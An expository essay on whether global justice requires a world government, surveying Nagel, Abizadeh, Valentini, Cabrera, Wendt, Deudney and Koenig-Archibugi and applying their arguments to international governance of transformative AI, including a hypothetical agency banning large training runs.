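# Whether global justice requires a world government, and what follows for governing transformative AI

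## What the question asks

Global justice is what people owe one another across state borders as a matter of right rather than charity. A world government is a single political authority that makes binding rules for everyone on an important range of issues and can enforce and fund them. Philosophers disagree over whether global justice requires a world government. *The Universal Republic* (Koenig-Archibugi 2024) traces the disagreement back to the early fourteenth century, when Dante thought that peace needed a single ruler of the world and his contemporary Pierre Dubois thought that any attempt to install one would bring endless war. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), which companies in a few countries are developing and which could change lives everywhere.

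Much of the difficulty comes from the words "as a matter of right." Someone who sends money to a distant stranger out of kindness may stop when she likes without wronging him. If he has a right to the money, she wrongs him by stopping, and it becomes reasonable to ask who may make her pay. Courts and tax offices settle that within a state, but there is often nobody to settle it across borders, so arguments about what people owe to foreigners soon become arguments about institutions.

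Global justice differs from international justice, which concerns what states owe each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015), theorists of global justice focus on individual people and ask who has duties towards them, including governments and perhaps also companies, international organisations and private individuals. On the same account, a problem is one of global justice when it affects people in more than one state or when no state can solve it without the others. Poverty, climate change and pandemics are the usual examples.

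Much of the modern debate grew out of a restriction that the American philosopher John Rawls placed on his theory. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. He set much weaker requirements between states, roughly those of the international law of his day. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge found this inconsistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains. They argued that people don't earn being born in a rich country any more than they earn being born to rich parents, and that world trade already draws people in different countries into one scheme of cooperation. Rawls kept the restriction in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he argued that well-ordered societies must help societies whose circumstances prevent them from having decent institutions,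 but have no further duty to make wealth equal.

### Equal standing and common institutions

Beitz and Pogge are cosmopolitans. Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every human being has equal moral standing, whatever their citizenship. Institutional cosmopolitanism adds that this equal standing calls for political institutions above the state. Few cosmopolitans have wanted a world government, and Diogenes the Cynic, who called himself a citizen of the world in the fourth century BCE, left no sign of wanting one. Critics often assume that a cosmopolitan must want a world state, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) treats that assumption as a straw man.

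Suppose two people agree that a child's death from malaria in Niger matters exactly as much as a child's death in Norway. One wants a global health ministry with the power to tax. The other thinks that national ministries know their own clinics better and would save more children if richer states sent them money under a treaty. They disagree about administration, and perhaps about the evidence, but not about the children's moral standing. Brian Barry, quoted in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state* (Dufek, 2013), argued more generally that one can count everybody's interests equally and still conclude that a system of states with only weak international authority serves those interests best. Beitz went further and left the choice of structure to political science.

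Dufek doubts that the gap has much practical use. He separates weak from strong versions of moral cosmopolitanism. A weak version might ask only that people not harm foreigners or use them merely as means, and almost any set of institutions could accommodate that. A strong version compares people's shares across the whole world, defends the full list of human rights, or demands on principle that global institutions become democratic. Dufek argues that a strong version could be realized only with a global power to coerce. He grants that the two cosmopolitanisms are distinct concepts, so the malaria example holds as a point of logic. But the treaty's defender still has to explain how to get rich, unwilling states to pay and keep paying.

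### From treaty to world state

To count as a government, such a global power would have to meet Koenig-Archibugi's three conditions for a state. It must have the authority to make collectively binding rules on an important range of issues, though not necessarily on all of them. It must be able to enforce those rules, by coercion where necessary. And it must be able to obtain the resources it needs through some form of taxation. A state needs enough authority and money to protect people from the power of others, but it does not need a monopoly on making rules, enforcing them or collecting taxes. The United States, for example, is a state even though California also makes laws, employs police and collects taxes.

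A world government is a state, in this sense, with authority over everyone. It need not be democratic (Dante proposed a monarchy) or make most decisions. Nearly all modern proposals are federal, with a constitution that reserves many decisions for national and local governments.

Other writers require more of a world government. Rawls meant a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, counted complete disarmament of states among its minimum features, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). Some disagreements about world government are therefore partly about what the term means. Pogge, for instance, rejects a central body with ultimate authority over everything, but he would let central bodies enforce law in certain fields. If those bodies could also tax, they might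 well meet Koenig-Archibugi's conditions for a state.

Many arrangements are possible short of a world state. The least demanding is a treaty, in which states promise one another to do or refrain from something and mostly judge for themselves whether the others have complied. A treaty may also rely on an agency with inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can inspect and report, but it has no force of its own to stop them.

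A supranational body, such as the European Union, can make rules that bind even the members that voted against them. EU regulations apply directly to people and companies in the member states, and the European Commission fines firms that break competition law, but armies, prisons and most taxes remain national. A federal world state would have its own means of coercion and power to tax, and would deal with its citizens directly, not only through their national governments. In a unitary world state, lower governments would hold only the powers the centre lent them, or would not exist. Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian who sat in the French revolutionary Convention, wanted to replace every existing state with one republic of individuals.

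A global authority is any international body with power to bind states, companies or people on some matter. Every world government would be a global authority, but a global authority with a narrow task and no taxes or police would not be a world government. Each step from a narrow authority toward a world government reduces states' sovereignty, which is their final legal authority over a territory or subject matter. Sovereignty can be split by subject, so a state might give up final authority over nuclear material and keep it over schools.

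It is hard to say whether the United Nations counts as a world government. Its Security Council can make decisions that bind all members, and the political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that the defining features of statehood already exist at the global level, at least in rudimentary form. Koenig-Archibugi replies that countries still choose whether to take part in enforcement, which is not how law works inside a state, and that the veto of the five permanent members is hard to reconcile with democratic principles.

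### Why AI has revived the question

Transformative AI means AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the term is defined by its effects, a system with a fairly narrow range of abilities could qualify if its consequences were large enough. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities, and means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field.

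Transformative AI would clearly meet the tests for a problem of global justice. A developer's mistake in one country could harm people in every other, and a developer who succeeded might gain wealth or power over people who had no say in the project. A government that restrained its own companies would not protect its people from companies elsewhere, and might fear falling behind them. Governments have begun to discuss common rules, but no existing body has authority over AI development worldwide.

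The idea that a technology can become too dangerous for separate states to manage predates AI. After the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, atomic scientists lobbied for a world federal government whose main functions would include controlling atomic energy, and in 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The campaign failed because of the mutual distrust of the Cold War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on world government. AI adds the difficulty that a body strong enough to stop every dangerous project would probably have the most capable systems, and might itself escape all control.

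### Three senses of "require"

The claim that justice requires a world government is ambiguous, and its practical implications depend on what "requires" means. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, distinguishes three senses of the word. He applies them to what Rawls called the basic structure, roughly the main political and economic institutions of a society. The same distinction applies to world government, but a basic structure need not be a government, so someone could grant that justice requires a global basic structure and still deny that it requires a world state.

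A world government might be an *existence condition* of justice, so that without one no claims of justice arise among human beings at large. Similarly, a shove can be a foul only in a game of football, though the same shove in the street may still be wrong. If this reading is right, the absence of a world government does not make the world unjust, and justice gives nobody a reason to create one. As a matter of justice, a person in Lagos could not claim a share in the wealth of an AI company in California, though she might still have a claim to humanitarian help.

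A world government might instead be an *instrumental condition* of global justice. The claims exist already, but people cannot fully satisfy them without a world government, much as a large city cannot keep its inhabitants healthy without sewers. On this view, the lack of a world government is a reason to create one. For AI, the view would be that people everywhere have a claim to protection from a reckless developer, and that only a body with worldwide powers could provide it.

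On the last reading, a world government is a *constitutive condition* of justice. It is part of justice, as a jury is part of a jury trial, and not merely a tool for achieving it. If justice includes an equal say for each person in decisions that shape everyone's life, and only a world government could give people this say, then an arrangement that kept everyone safe and prosperous without it would still fall short of justice. People would have a complaint against a company that built superintelligence without asking them, however careful and generous the company was.

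Feasibility matters differently depending on the kind of condition. Abizadeh points out that when an institution is an instrumental or constitutive condition, justice demands that people bring it about, but only if it could exist. Proof that a world government was impossible would therefore defeat the demand for one. For someone who regards a world government as an existence condition, the same proof would show that global justice is impossible too.

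Writers on world government hold four positions, which rely on different senses of "requires". Thomas Nagel argues that socio-economic justice cannot exist without a state, which implies, in the summary given by Cohen and Sabel (2006) in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, that there can be no global justice without a global state. Defenders of a democratic world state, such as Koenig-Archibugi, argue on both instrumental and constitutive grounds that people can control the harm and coercion that cross borders only through a common government that they elect. Those who would divide authority between states and global bodies accept that justice requires institutions above the state but deny that these must form a state of their own. Many of them share Immanuel Kant's fear that a single world government would become a despotism. Opponents of any global body with coercive power reject the instrumental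 claim outright, because they expect such a body to threaten the freedom and peace it was meant to secure. They would leave coercion to states, which can check one another and cooperate by consent.

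## The view that justice needs a state to enforce it

In *The Problem of Global Justice*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (2005) defends a view that he thinks most people in rich countries already hold. On this view, they owe a starving foreigner help, but not the equal opportunities or the share of national wealth that they owe a fellow citizen. Nagel finds it hard to choose between this view and cosmopolitanism, and concludes only that this view is probably correct.

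Nagel's subject is socio-economic justice, so he leaves aside war crimes and crimes against humanity. Humanitarian duties depend on how badly off someone is in absolute terms, whereas socio-economic justice depends on how people's positions compare and what caused the differences. Nagel cites figures, already some years old when he wrote, according to which almost a fifth of humanity lived on less than a dollar a day while the 15 per cent in high-income economies averaged 75 dollars. He thinks there is a duty to relieve poverty on this scale, whatever one believes about justice. The dispute is about whether inequality would still be unjust once everybody had enough, for example if nobody went hungry but Norwegians were still fifty times richer than Nigeriens.

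### Two arguments

Nagel has two arguments that justice of this kind does not extend across national borders, and a critic could refute one without refuting the other. The first comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who thought that people without a government live in a state of war.

1. Socio-economic justice depends on large numbers of people following the same rules for a long time, through institutions that shape their lives.
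2. Even people who want to live justly cannot do this alone. They need assurance that enough others will comply.
3. In a large population, only a central authority that settles the rules and has a monopoly of force can give that assurance.
4. No such authority exists over the whole world.
5. The world as a whole therefore has no order that could be just or unjust in the full sense. People can only hope for just global institutions and be ready to support them.

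Nagel thinks centralized enforcement is necessary even where nearly everyone wants to be just. People of good will still need someone to decide which of several fair tax systems they will all use, and a few people who don't comply can make the system collapse. A rich person who wants fair taxes can give money away but cannot create a tax system alone.

The second argument concerns the relation between people who live under one government, and it does not depend on assurance. Nagel calls the view behind it the political conception of justice.

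1. Some duties hold between all human beings. Nobody may kill or enslave another, and people must rescue others from extreme need when they can do so without serious sacrifice.
2. Claims to equality, such as equal citizenship and equal opportunity, arise only among people who are subject to a coercive system that acts in their name.
3. Nobody has a duty to enter such a system with everyone else.
4. International bodies do not act in the name of individuals. States create them by bargaining and enforce their decisions.
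5. People therefore owe one another humanitarian help and respect for human rights across borders today, but not equality.

Nagel accepts Beitz and Pogge's point that nobody earns their nationality, but he defends the second premise by arguing that each citizen has two roles, as a subject of the laws and as one of the people in whose name officials make them. Suppose a state's inheritance law leaves some children with fortunes and others with nothing. Every citizen must obey the law and shares responsibility for it, so every citizen may ask why she should accept it. A foreigner turned away at the border may suffer far more from the immigration law, but nobody treats him as an author of that law or asks him to uphold it. Nagel concludes that the state need not justify it to him by the standard of equality. The state must still respect his human rights, which in extreme cases may include a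 right to enter.

Someone who accepts only the first argument can be a cosmopolitan and will regret that the world has no sovereign. If the second argument is right, there is nothing to regret, because duties of justice arise only under a shared sovereign, just as the duties of a spouse arise only in marriage.

### Why Hobbes could do without a world sovereign

In *Leviathan* (excerpted in Pomona College's teaching notes), Hobbes argues that a covenant of mutual trust is invalid while either side fears that the other will not keep it, and that there can be no injustice until something removes that fear. Kings have no power above them to remove it, but Hobbes thought a sovereign over kings was much less urgent than a sovereign within each country.

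Nagel explains that, for Hobbes, the point of justice is each person's own security and prosperity, which a national sovereign can provide while remaining hostile to all other sovereigns. Hobbes compared kings, with forts and guns along their frontiers, to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. But because kings protect their subjects' work behind those frontiers, their enmity does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

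That reasoning depends on each state being able to keep foreign dangers out. A fort could protect a weaver from a foreign army, but not from a nuclear missile or an AI system that a foreign company had lost control of. If states could not protect their subjects from a danger by acting separately, Hobbes's premises would favour a power over states, at least for that danger. Nagel is dissatisfied with Hobbes for another reason. Most people now think that justice rests partly on concern for others, and someone with that concern will not be content merely because her own country is safe.

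### Justice without enforcement

In *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, Tan (2006) distinguishes the claim that justice must be enforceable from the claim that equality becomes an issue only among people who share a coercive legal order. He thinks the second claim is more powerful, and he gives two answers to the first. One is that people can know what justice demands even when nobody can enforce it. For example, the United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their GDP in development aid, and one can hold that justice requires this and that most of them fail in their duty.

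The example is a weaker objection to Nagel than it may seem. He agrees with Hobbes that people can discover true principles of justice through moral reasoning without a state. A country can also pay its 0.7 per cent whatever others do, so it needs no assurance that they will pay too, and Tan himself notes that the target aims to end deprivation, not to make people equal. Equal opportunity across the world would need common rules on tax and property, which no country could create alone, though each could still do something towards it. Abizadeh argues that where the full means to justice are missing, people should use the next-best means to achieve part of it, and Nagel's first argument gives no clear reason to reject this.

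Tan also replies that states comply with a good deal of international law because courts and other institutions create expectations that governments have reasons to meet. Nagel himself gives the example of the Basel Committee, in which thirteen central banks were then represented. It agreed on how much capital banks must hold, and each central bank applied the standard at home without a world sovereign to enforce it. This shows that assurance does not always need a central monopoly of force. But the committee had few members, and each had an interest in stable banks, so the example is weak evidence that rich countries would keep complying with rules that made them permanently poorer.

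### Coercion in whose name?

Much of the criticism concerns Nagel's requirement that the coercive system act in people's name. Abizadeh calls the result perverse. If equality is due only to people in whose name the state claims to act, a tyrant can escape the demand by dropping that claim and ruling by force alone. The closer his rule comes to slavery, the less anyone can criticise it as unjust. Class notes in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) raise a milder objection. Subjects of an authoritarian state have less responsibility for its laws than citizens of a democracy, so on Nagel's view their claim to equality ought to be weaker, which seems backwards.

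Nagel anticipated the case of colonial rule and answered it by reading "in their name" broadly. A colonial government that claims political authority purports to rule by more than force. It provides a system of law, expects the population to uphold it, and presents it as serving their interests. That gives the people claims of justice, even though they make none of the laws. Nearly all real tyrants would meet so broad a test, since they insist that their subjects have a duty to obey.

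Abizadeh replies that some cases of pure coercion must fail the requirement, or it would add nothing to the bare fact of coercion. Nagel can answer that slavery violates a human right that holds everywhere. The slave objects to being enslaved, and an equal share of the plantation's income would hardly satisfy him. This seems right about slavery, but the same answer does not work for borders. The slaveholder must stop coercing the slave, whereas the state may keep turning migrants away, and on Nagel's view it need not give their interests equal weight when deciding whom to admit.

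In *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, Laura Valentini argues that Nagel and others define coercion too narrowly, and she accuses them of a "fetishism of state coercion". A highwayman does not claim to rob anyone in the victim's name, yet he must justify what he does. On her account, people coerce others whenever they foreseeably, avoidably and nontrivially restrict their freedom, whether directly or through a system of rules that enough people support. European and American farm subsidies limit what farmers in poor countries can earn, and mobile capital pushes governments to cut taxes that would have paid for justice at home. Valentini thinks these restrictions need justifying in the same way as a state's laws, even though no world police force is involved.

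The example of the highwayman is a weaker objection to Nagel than the example of farm subsidies. A highwayman must return his victim's purse and stop the threats, but he doesn't owe the victim an equal share of anything, so the need to justify coercion does not by itself create a claim to equality. Nagel can condemn robbery as a violation of universal rights. He also calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their farmers at the expense of producers in poor ones, though he bases this on humanity and not on socio-economic justice.

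Global economic rules pose a harder problem for Nagel. He says that an institution must offer people terms that meet a higher standard if they cannot decline to join it. He treats trade agreements as voluntary even where staying out would do a country serious harm. But a small exporting country may have about as much choice over joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) as an ordinary citizen has over leaving the country of her birth. If so, Nagel's reason for holding states to a higher standard also applies, to some extent, to the WTO. He could reply that the WTO's members are governments and that it does not demand obedience from individuals, but its rules still affect those individuals.

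### Between charity and equality

In the comments on a blog post, *Nagel's Atlas* (Harry 2005), the philosopher Chris Bertram objected that Nagel makes justice all or nothing, so that it would apply in full on the first day of a world state and not at all the day before. Bertram preferred the position of A. J. Julius, who shares Nagel's starting assumptions but, in Bertram's summary, argues that demands for redistribution can grow gradually as people's cooperative projects extend beyond their states.

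Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, allow for norms that are stronger than charity and weaker than equality. They distinguish two forms of statism. Strong statism, which they attribute to Nagel, holds that people owe each other only humanitarian help in the absence of a state. Weak statism holds that full equality needs a state but that people can owe each other more than humanitarian help without one. Their cases include the WTO and the International Labour Organization, which sets labour standards. Suppose a trade body drafts a rule that will close most of the textile mills in one country. The mill workers may have no claim to incomes equal to those of workers elsewhere. They might still have a claim that the body hear them, give them reasons and give their losses some weight, even if none of them would starve.

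Nagel rejects a sliding scale of this general kind, on which a New Yorker would owe a coffee grower in Brazil, who belongs to the same trading system, a fraction of the concern for equality that she owes a lettuce picker in California. He argues that trade rules are "pure" contracts between states. Contracts within a state can produce just results because they operate against a background of tax and property law, but no such background exists between states. If the rules are not made in the name of the individuals they affect, he sees no reason for them to create even a weak presumption of equal treatment.

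This works better against Julius than against Cohen and Sabel. The mill workers are asking for a hearing, not a fraction of equality, and Nagel's argument that equality depends on joint authorship does not show that a hearing also depends on it.

The European Union also blurs the line between states and other institutions. Another participant in the discussion of *Nagel's Atlas*, James Wimberley, pointed out that EU law gave him a right to live in Spain that bound the Spanish courts and parliament, although the EU is not a state. Nagel treats the EU as a case of states delegating part of their authority by treaty. He predicts that a true European federation would face stronger demands for justice than many Europeans are willing to accept. But delegated authority can grow for decades without any single treaty creating a state, and it seems odd that the duties of justice should all arise at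 once somewhere in that process.

### A duty to create a global community

Abizadeh uses Rawls's account of why institutions matter to argue that they are an instrumental condition of justice, so people who lack them should create them. A long series of fair bargains can concentrate wealth until later bargains are no longer fair, and no individual trader can foresee or prevent this. Only common institutions can correct it, so people who trade with each other need them whether or not they share a state.

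Valentini reaches a similar conclusion through Kant, who held that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and submit to a common law. In her reading, the restrictions that people impose on each other before there is a state already raise the problem of justice, and a justly governed authority solves it. On this view, Nagel mistakes the state for the source of the problem when it is part of the solution.

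Nagel accepts that people have a duty to leave the state of nature, but he limits its purpose to securing peace, law and the most basic rights. They can fulfil this duty locally, with whatever community is ready to join them. He says that everyone may have a right to live in a just society, but nobody has a duty to live in one just society with everyone.

This is a good answer as long as local states can provide security. Where they can't, Nagel's premises support a wider authority, but for the sake of security, not equality. If that authority made coercive rules in the name of everyone under it, those people would acquire claims to equality against one another. Someone could therefore accept the whole political conception and still arrive at global justice, without assuming that people owed each other equality at the start.

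### Power before legitimacy

Nagel expects global justice to come in stages, if it comes at all, but he doubts that a demand for justice will start the process. In the history of states, he argues, rulers usually concentrated power first, and the governed demanded a voice in it later. The founders of the United States, for example, protected slavery because they could not otherwise have united the thirteen former colonies. Later reformers could then contest the central power that resulted. By analogy, he thinks the most likely path to global justice begins with global institutions that are effective and tolerable to the most powerful states, but plainly unjust and illegitimate. Once these exist, people can demand that they become fairer.

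Nagel calls this a speculation, and it is separate from his argument about what people owe one another. In his one main example, reform did follow, but it required a civil war. The pattern also depends on subjects being able to take over or redirect the power without destroying it. A global body that controlled the most capable AI systems might be able to defeat every attempt at reform, which would make its injustice permanent.

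### A ban on AI training runs

Suppose a treaty creates an agency that bans developers from using more than a certain amount of computation to train an AI model. The agency has its own inspectors, prosecutors and prison. An engineer in Bangalore who breaks the ban answers directly to the agency, whatever her government thinks. Would this create claims of equality among everyone bound by the ban? Nagel's article does not discuss AI, so any answer has to be inferred from his view.

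The agency clearly coerces individuals, unlike the World Health Organization or the International Monetary Fund. It is less clear whether it does so in those individuals' name, since states signed the treaty and the agency might describe itself as the states' agent. But it would also tell the engineer that she had a duty to obey, and it would defend the ban as protecting all human beings, including her. Nagel thought similar features were enough to give colonial subjects claims of justice against a government they had not chosen. By that broad test, the agency acts in everyone's name, which gives rise to claims of justice.

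These claims would plausibly cover what the agency controls. If it licensed three companies to train models above the limit, everyone else would have to respect a rule that made those companies rich, and could ask why they should accept it without a share in the proceeds or a say in who received the licences. The claims are very unlikely to extend to full economic equality, because the agency does not tax anyone, run schools or define property, and forbidding a farmer in Niger to train a very large model does not entitle her to an equal share of the world's income.

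Nagel comes close to this when he says that a stronger international authority would face pressure to distribute the burdens and benefits of its policies justly, though he may only be predicting what people will demand. If he means it as a moral claim, it fits poorly with his rejection of a sliding scale, because it gives people a claim to equality in one matter but not in others. He could reply that an agency with a single task is not sovereign and creates no claims to equality. The engineer could then object to torture or an unfair trial, but she could not object on grounds of equality if the agency exempted American companies from the ban.

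The treaty's drafters could avoid the problem by leaving punishment to national courts. India would then try the engineer under an Indian statute and might give her the same sentence. This would matter a great deal to Nagel, because she could then claim equality only from her fellow Indians. The arrangement would also suit rich countries, which in his account want more effective global institutions without the obligations that might come with them. Valentini would presumably reply that people everywhere still live under the same rule, and that what they owe one another should not depend on who punishes violations.

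## The case for a democratic world state

Nagel thinks that people may leave the state of nature with whichever community is ready to join them, whereas the Prussian revolutionary Anacharsis Cloots thought they had to leave it with everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cloots based his single republic of individuals on social contract theory. He held that sovereignty belonged to humankind as a whole, and that only a legislature elected from every part of the world could fully realise the rights France had declared in 1789. Robespierre attacked his "obstinacy in speaking of a universal republic", and the revolutionary government guillotined Cloots. Koenig-Archibugi recounts that the philosopher Condorcet had backed Cloots in public but called the universal republic a "puerile illusion" in a manuscript published posthumously.

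Most of Cloots's modern successors want a federation instead. Some argue from what rich states owe to poor people abroad, and others from the danger of war.

### Equal claims and unwilling states

Luis Cabrera, a political scientist at Griffith University in Australia, argued in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004) that a world state is probably the only way to secure the rights that moral cosmopolitans believe in. Dufek uses similar reasoning to claim that strong moral cosmopolitanism needs a global power to coerce. The argument is roughly as follows.

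1. Every human being has an equal claim to certain goods, such as basic rights or a fair share of the world's wealth.
2. Meeting these claims would cost rich and powerful states a great deal, year after year.
3. The governments of those states answer to their own citizens, so they will often refuse to pay, or promise to pay and then stop.
4. Under a voluntary arrangement, nobody can make them continue.
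5. The claims will therefore go unmet unless an authority above the states can tax them or their citizens and enforce its decisions.

States keep many of their promises without a higher authority to enforce them, but usually because every party gains from the bargain and can retaliate if another cheats. If France raises its tariffs on Brazilian steel, Brazil can raise its tariffs on French wine. But if France cuts its aid to Niger, Niger cannot retaliate in kind, because it gives France no aid. Redistribution lacks the mutual threat of retaliation, so the success of trade agreements is weak evidence that rich states would keep paying.

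Free riding adds to the difficulty. The assurance that Nagel describes might be enough for a government that wants to end malaria but would prefer that others pay, but it would not persuade a government that does not care about malaria. Cabrera and Dufek need coercion for these indifferent governments.

Cabrera's argument also covers people whose own government wrongs them. For *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020), he interviewed Dalits, members of the castes once called untouchable, who were using United Nations bodies to press India to act against caste discrimination. Their critics in the governing party mostly saw them as disloyal. According to *New and Notable Publications*, an annotated bibliography of research on world government, Cabrera uses their example to answer the charge that cosmopolitans arrogantly impose their values on other cultures. Democratic institutions above the state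 would treat Dalits and ministers as political equals and let either challenge the state's actions. This seems a fair answer where some of a culture's own members want the right to appeal, but it is less persuasive where nearly everyone in a country, including the people outsiders regard as victims, rejects the outside body.

Experience in the European Union counts against the fourth step. Michael Zürn and his colleagues found high levels of compliance with EU law, although the Union has no police force or army to coerce its members. *Is global democracy possible?* (Koenig-Archibugi 2011) took this as evidence that a common political order needs some concentration of power but not a full monopoly of force. Eva Erman reaches a similar view from democratic theory, arguing that global democracy needs lawmaking bodies above the state, and perhaps courts, but not necessarily an executive. Dufek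 can reply that EU law relies on national courts and police, and that members comply partly because leaving the common market would hurt them. A poor country could not offer Germany anything comparable in return for a permanent transfer of income.

Democracy can exist without a strong central state, but the early United States suggests that the people who most need protection may not get it. Before the Civil War the federal government had no monopoly of force, and some scholars hesitate to call the country a state. It was largely democratic in the North and West, but in the South local elites denied black people their rights until well into the twentieth century. Francisco Gonzalez and Desmond King attribute this partly to the federal government's limited presence there.

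Two difficulties remain even if all five steps hold. First, Dufek's argument is conditional, and he accepts that a cosmopolitan may escape it by asking for less. Someone who is sure that a world state would be a disaster can therefore treat the argument as a reason to give up strong cosmopolitanism. Second, the argument depends on rich states being unwilling to pay, yet those same states would have to consent to a government that could make them pay. A state might accept a binding arrangement in a generous or frightened moment, knowing that it would be tempted to cheat later. People bind themselves in this way when they adopt constitutions. But this helps only with governments that are sometimes willing, and greater resistance from rich states makes the authority both more necessary and harder to establish.

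### A danger that no state can keep out

The argument from security relies on self-interest rather than generosity. The American political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that nuclear weapons have destroyed the safety behind national borders that let Hobbes's kings do without a superior. A state that cannot stop a missile is about as vulnerable as a person in Hobbes's state of nature, whom even a weaker neighbour can kill in his sleep. Hobbes's reason for individuals to accept a common government therefore now applies to states too.

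Deudney supports this with history. Tribes and fiefdoms merged into larger units when weapons made fighting among them intolerable, and he thinks it would be surprising if this process stopped before uniting the whole planet. Around 1960, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau also concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary. Both were leading American realists, who hold that states mainly pursue power and safety. Neither could explain how the United States and the Soviet Union would ever agree to a world state.

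Nuclear deterrence is the obvious alternative to a world state, and it has worked so far. Campbell Craig, a historian of international relations, argues in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that it cannot work for ever, because some day a warning system will fail or a leader will panic. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5 per cent each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one war within a century would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 per cent. Nobody knows the real annual figure, and it may rise or fall, but if it stays above some fixed positive level, a war will eventually happen.

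Craig also explains why writers on security doubt that stronger treaties and agencies would be enough. The international relations theorist Wendt calls the key problem "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". An agency can inspect a small state and threaten it with sanctions, but it cannot stop the United States, Russia or China from going to war. Craig points out that the European Union could not keep Britain, then a member, out of the Iraq war.

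### Wendt's five stages

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt combined Deudney's point about weapons with the philosopher Hegel's idea that people want others to recognise them as free and equal, not merely to leave them alive. Hegel thought that the struggle for recognition between individuals ends in the state. Wendt argued that it continues between states and groups, and that those who lack recognition become harder to ignore as weapons become more destructive. He expected the world to reach a world state in five stages.

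1. In a *system of states*, states do not recognise one another's right to exist, and any of them may conquer another.
2. In a *society of states*, they recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, so that individuals have no protection against foreign violence.
3. In a *world society*, they also recognise foreign individuals and settle disputes peacefully, but no state has to defend the victim if another turns aggressor.
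4. Under *collective security*, they defend one another, but each keeps the right to withdraw, so the weak still depend on the goodwill of the strong.
5. In a *world state*, states give up the right to use force on their own account, and common institutions guarantee recognition to everyone.

In each of the first four stages, somebody lacks secure recognition and has a reason to keep struggling, so Wendt concludes that only the fifth is stable. He expects setbacks and guesses that the process might take 200 years. The resulting state could be quite decentralised, and he thinks it would protect small cultures better than the present system, in which they depend on the choices of powerful states.

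Wendt's critics object to explaining a process by its outcome, because a world state that does not exist yet cannot cause anything today. Wendt anticipated this objection and borrowed from theories of self-organisation to answer it. A marble dropped into a bowl will settle at the bottom, whatever path it takes. We can predict this from the shape of the bowl, without supposing that the bottom pulls the marble towards it.

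This answers the complaint about causes running backwards, but it doesn't explain how Wendt knows the shape of the bowl. We can watch many marbles settle, but there has been only one modern system of states, and it has not settled. An unstable stage will change, but not necessarily into the next stage on the list. States could move back and forth between limited war and collective security for a thousand years. Since Wendt allows setbacks and sets no firm date, it is hard to say what he would accept as evidence that he was wrong.

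Other endings are possible. A nuclear war might leave no states to unite. One power might conquer the rest and keep them under control with means that earlier conquerors lacked. Wendt could answer that conquered people would go on struggling for recognition, so such an empire would not last. That has usually been true, but his answer assumes that the subjects will always have some way to struggle.

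Deudney shares Wendt's fear of nuclear war but not his confidence that states will leave anarchy behind. He thinks they may choose to put up with it until the war comes. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he proposed something much more limited than Wendt's world state, a "mutual restraint union" that would deal only with the most extreme threats to human security. Its members would hold one another's most dangerous weapons in check without putting a ruler over them all. His model is the early American republic, whose founders feared a strong centre almost as much as they feared war among the thirteen states.

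Deudney calls this a form of world government, though a union with so narrow a task might not meet Koenig-Archibugi's condition that a state must make binding rules on an important range of issues. Such a union would not give Cabrera and Dufek what they want, because common control of warheads does nothing for a child with malaria. Likewise, the security argument alone is no reason to support a world tax. The two arguments support different institutions, so a defender of a full democratic world state needs both, or some further argument.

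### The universal republic

Koenig-Archibugi offers a further argument and, unusually for this subject, a good deal of data. He describes a "universal republic", a name he takes from Cloots, with four features. It meets his three tests for a state, which are binding rules, enforcement and taxation. It is democratic, which means at least that citizens can organise, speak and inform themselves freely, and that all adults can choose and remove key officials in free, fair and frequent elections. It is also federal, and open on equal terms to every population that wants to join and freely elects its representatives.

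The republic could begin with some countries and grow, provided it had enough members and resources to protect its citizens from outsiders.

He wants it because people in one country already harm or coerce people in others, or profoundly affect their lives in other ways. If people should have an equal say in whatever has such power over them, as democrats believe about national politics, they should have one across borders too. He names climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI among the problems that require international cooperation. Unlike Dufek's argument, his does not begin with any particular distribution of wealth. A voter in Bangladesh would have a claim to a say over carbon emissions even if she earned as much as a Canadian.

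### What democracies need in order to survive

Many people who accept all this still think a world democracy is impossible because the world is too diverse, too poor, too unequal or too big. In a 2011 article, Koenig-Archibugi compared these claims with research on national democracies. He proposed calling something possible unless it would violate a necessary condition supported by empirical studies. By this standard, a single democracy that does not meet a supposedly necessary condition shows that the condition is not necessary.

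Diversity turned out to matter less than John Stuart Mill thought when he wrote that free institutions were "next to impossible" in a country of several nationalities. Steven Fish and Robin Brooks compared 166 countries and found that ethnic, linguistic and religious divisions had no significant effect on democracy after controlling for income and other factors. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990, democracies arose at almost every level of income but lasted longer in richer countries. A poor world could therefore become democratic, but it would have more trouble staying democratic if it remained poor.

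The case is less clear on inequality. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. The world scored about 64 in 1998. That was somewhat, but not vastly, higher than the scores of three democracies, Brazil (59.1 in 1998), South Africa (59.3 in 1995) and Chile (57.1 in 2000).

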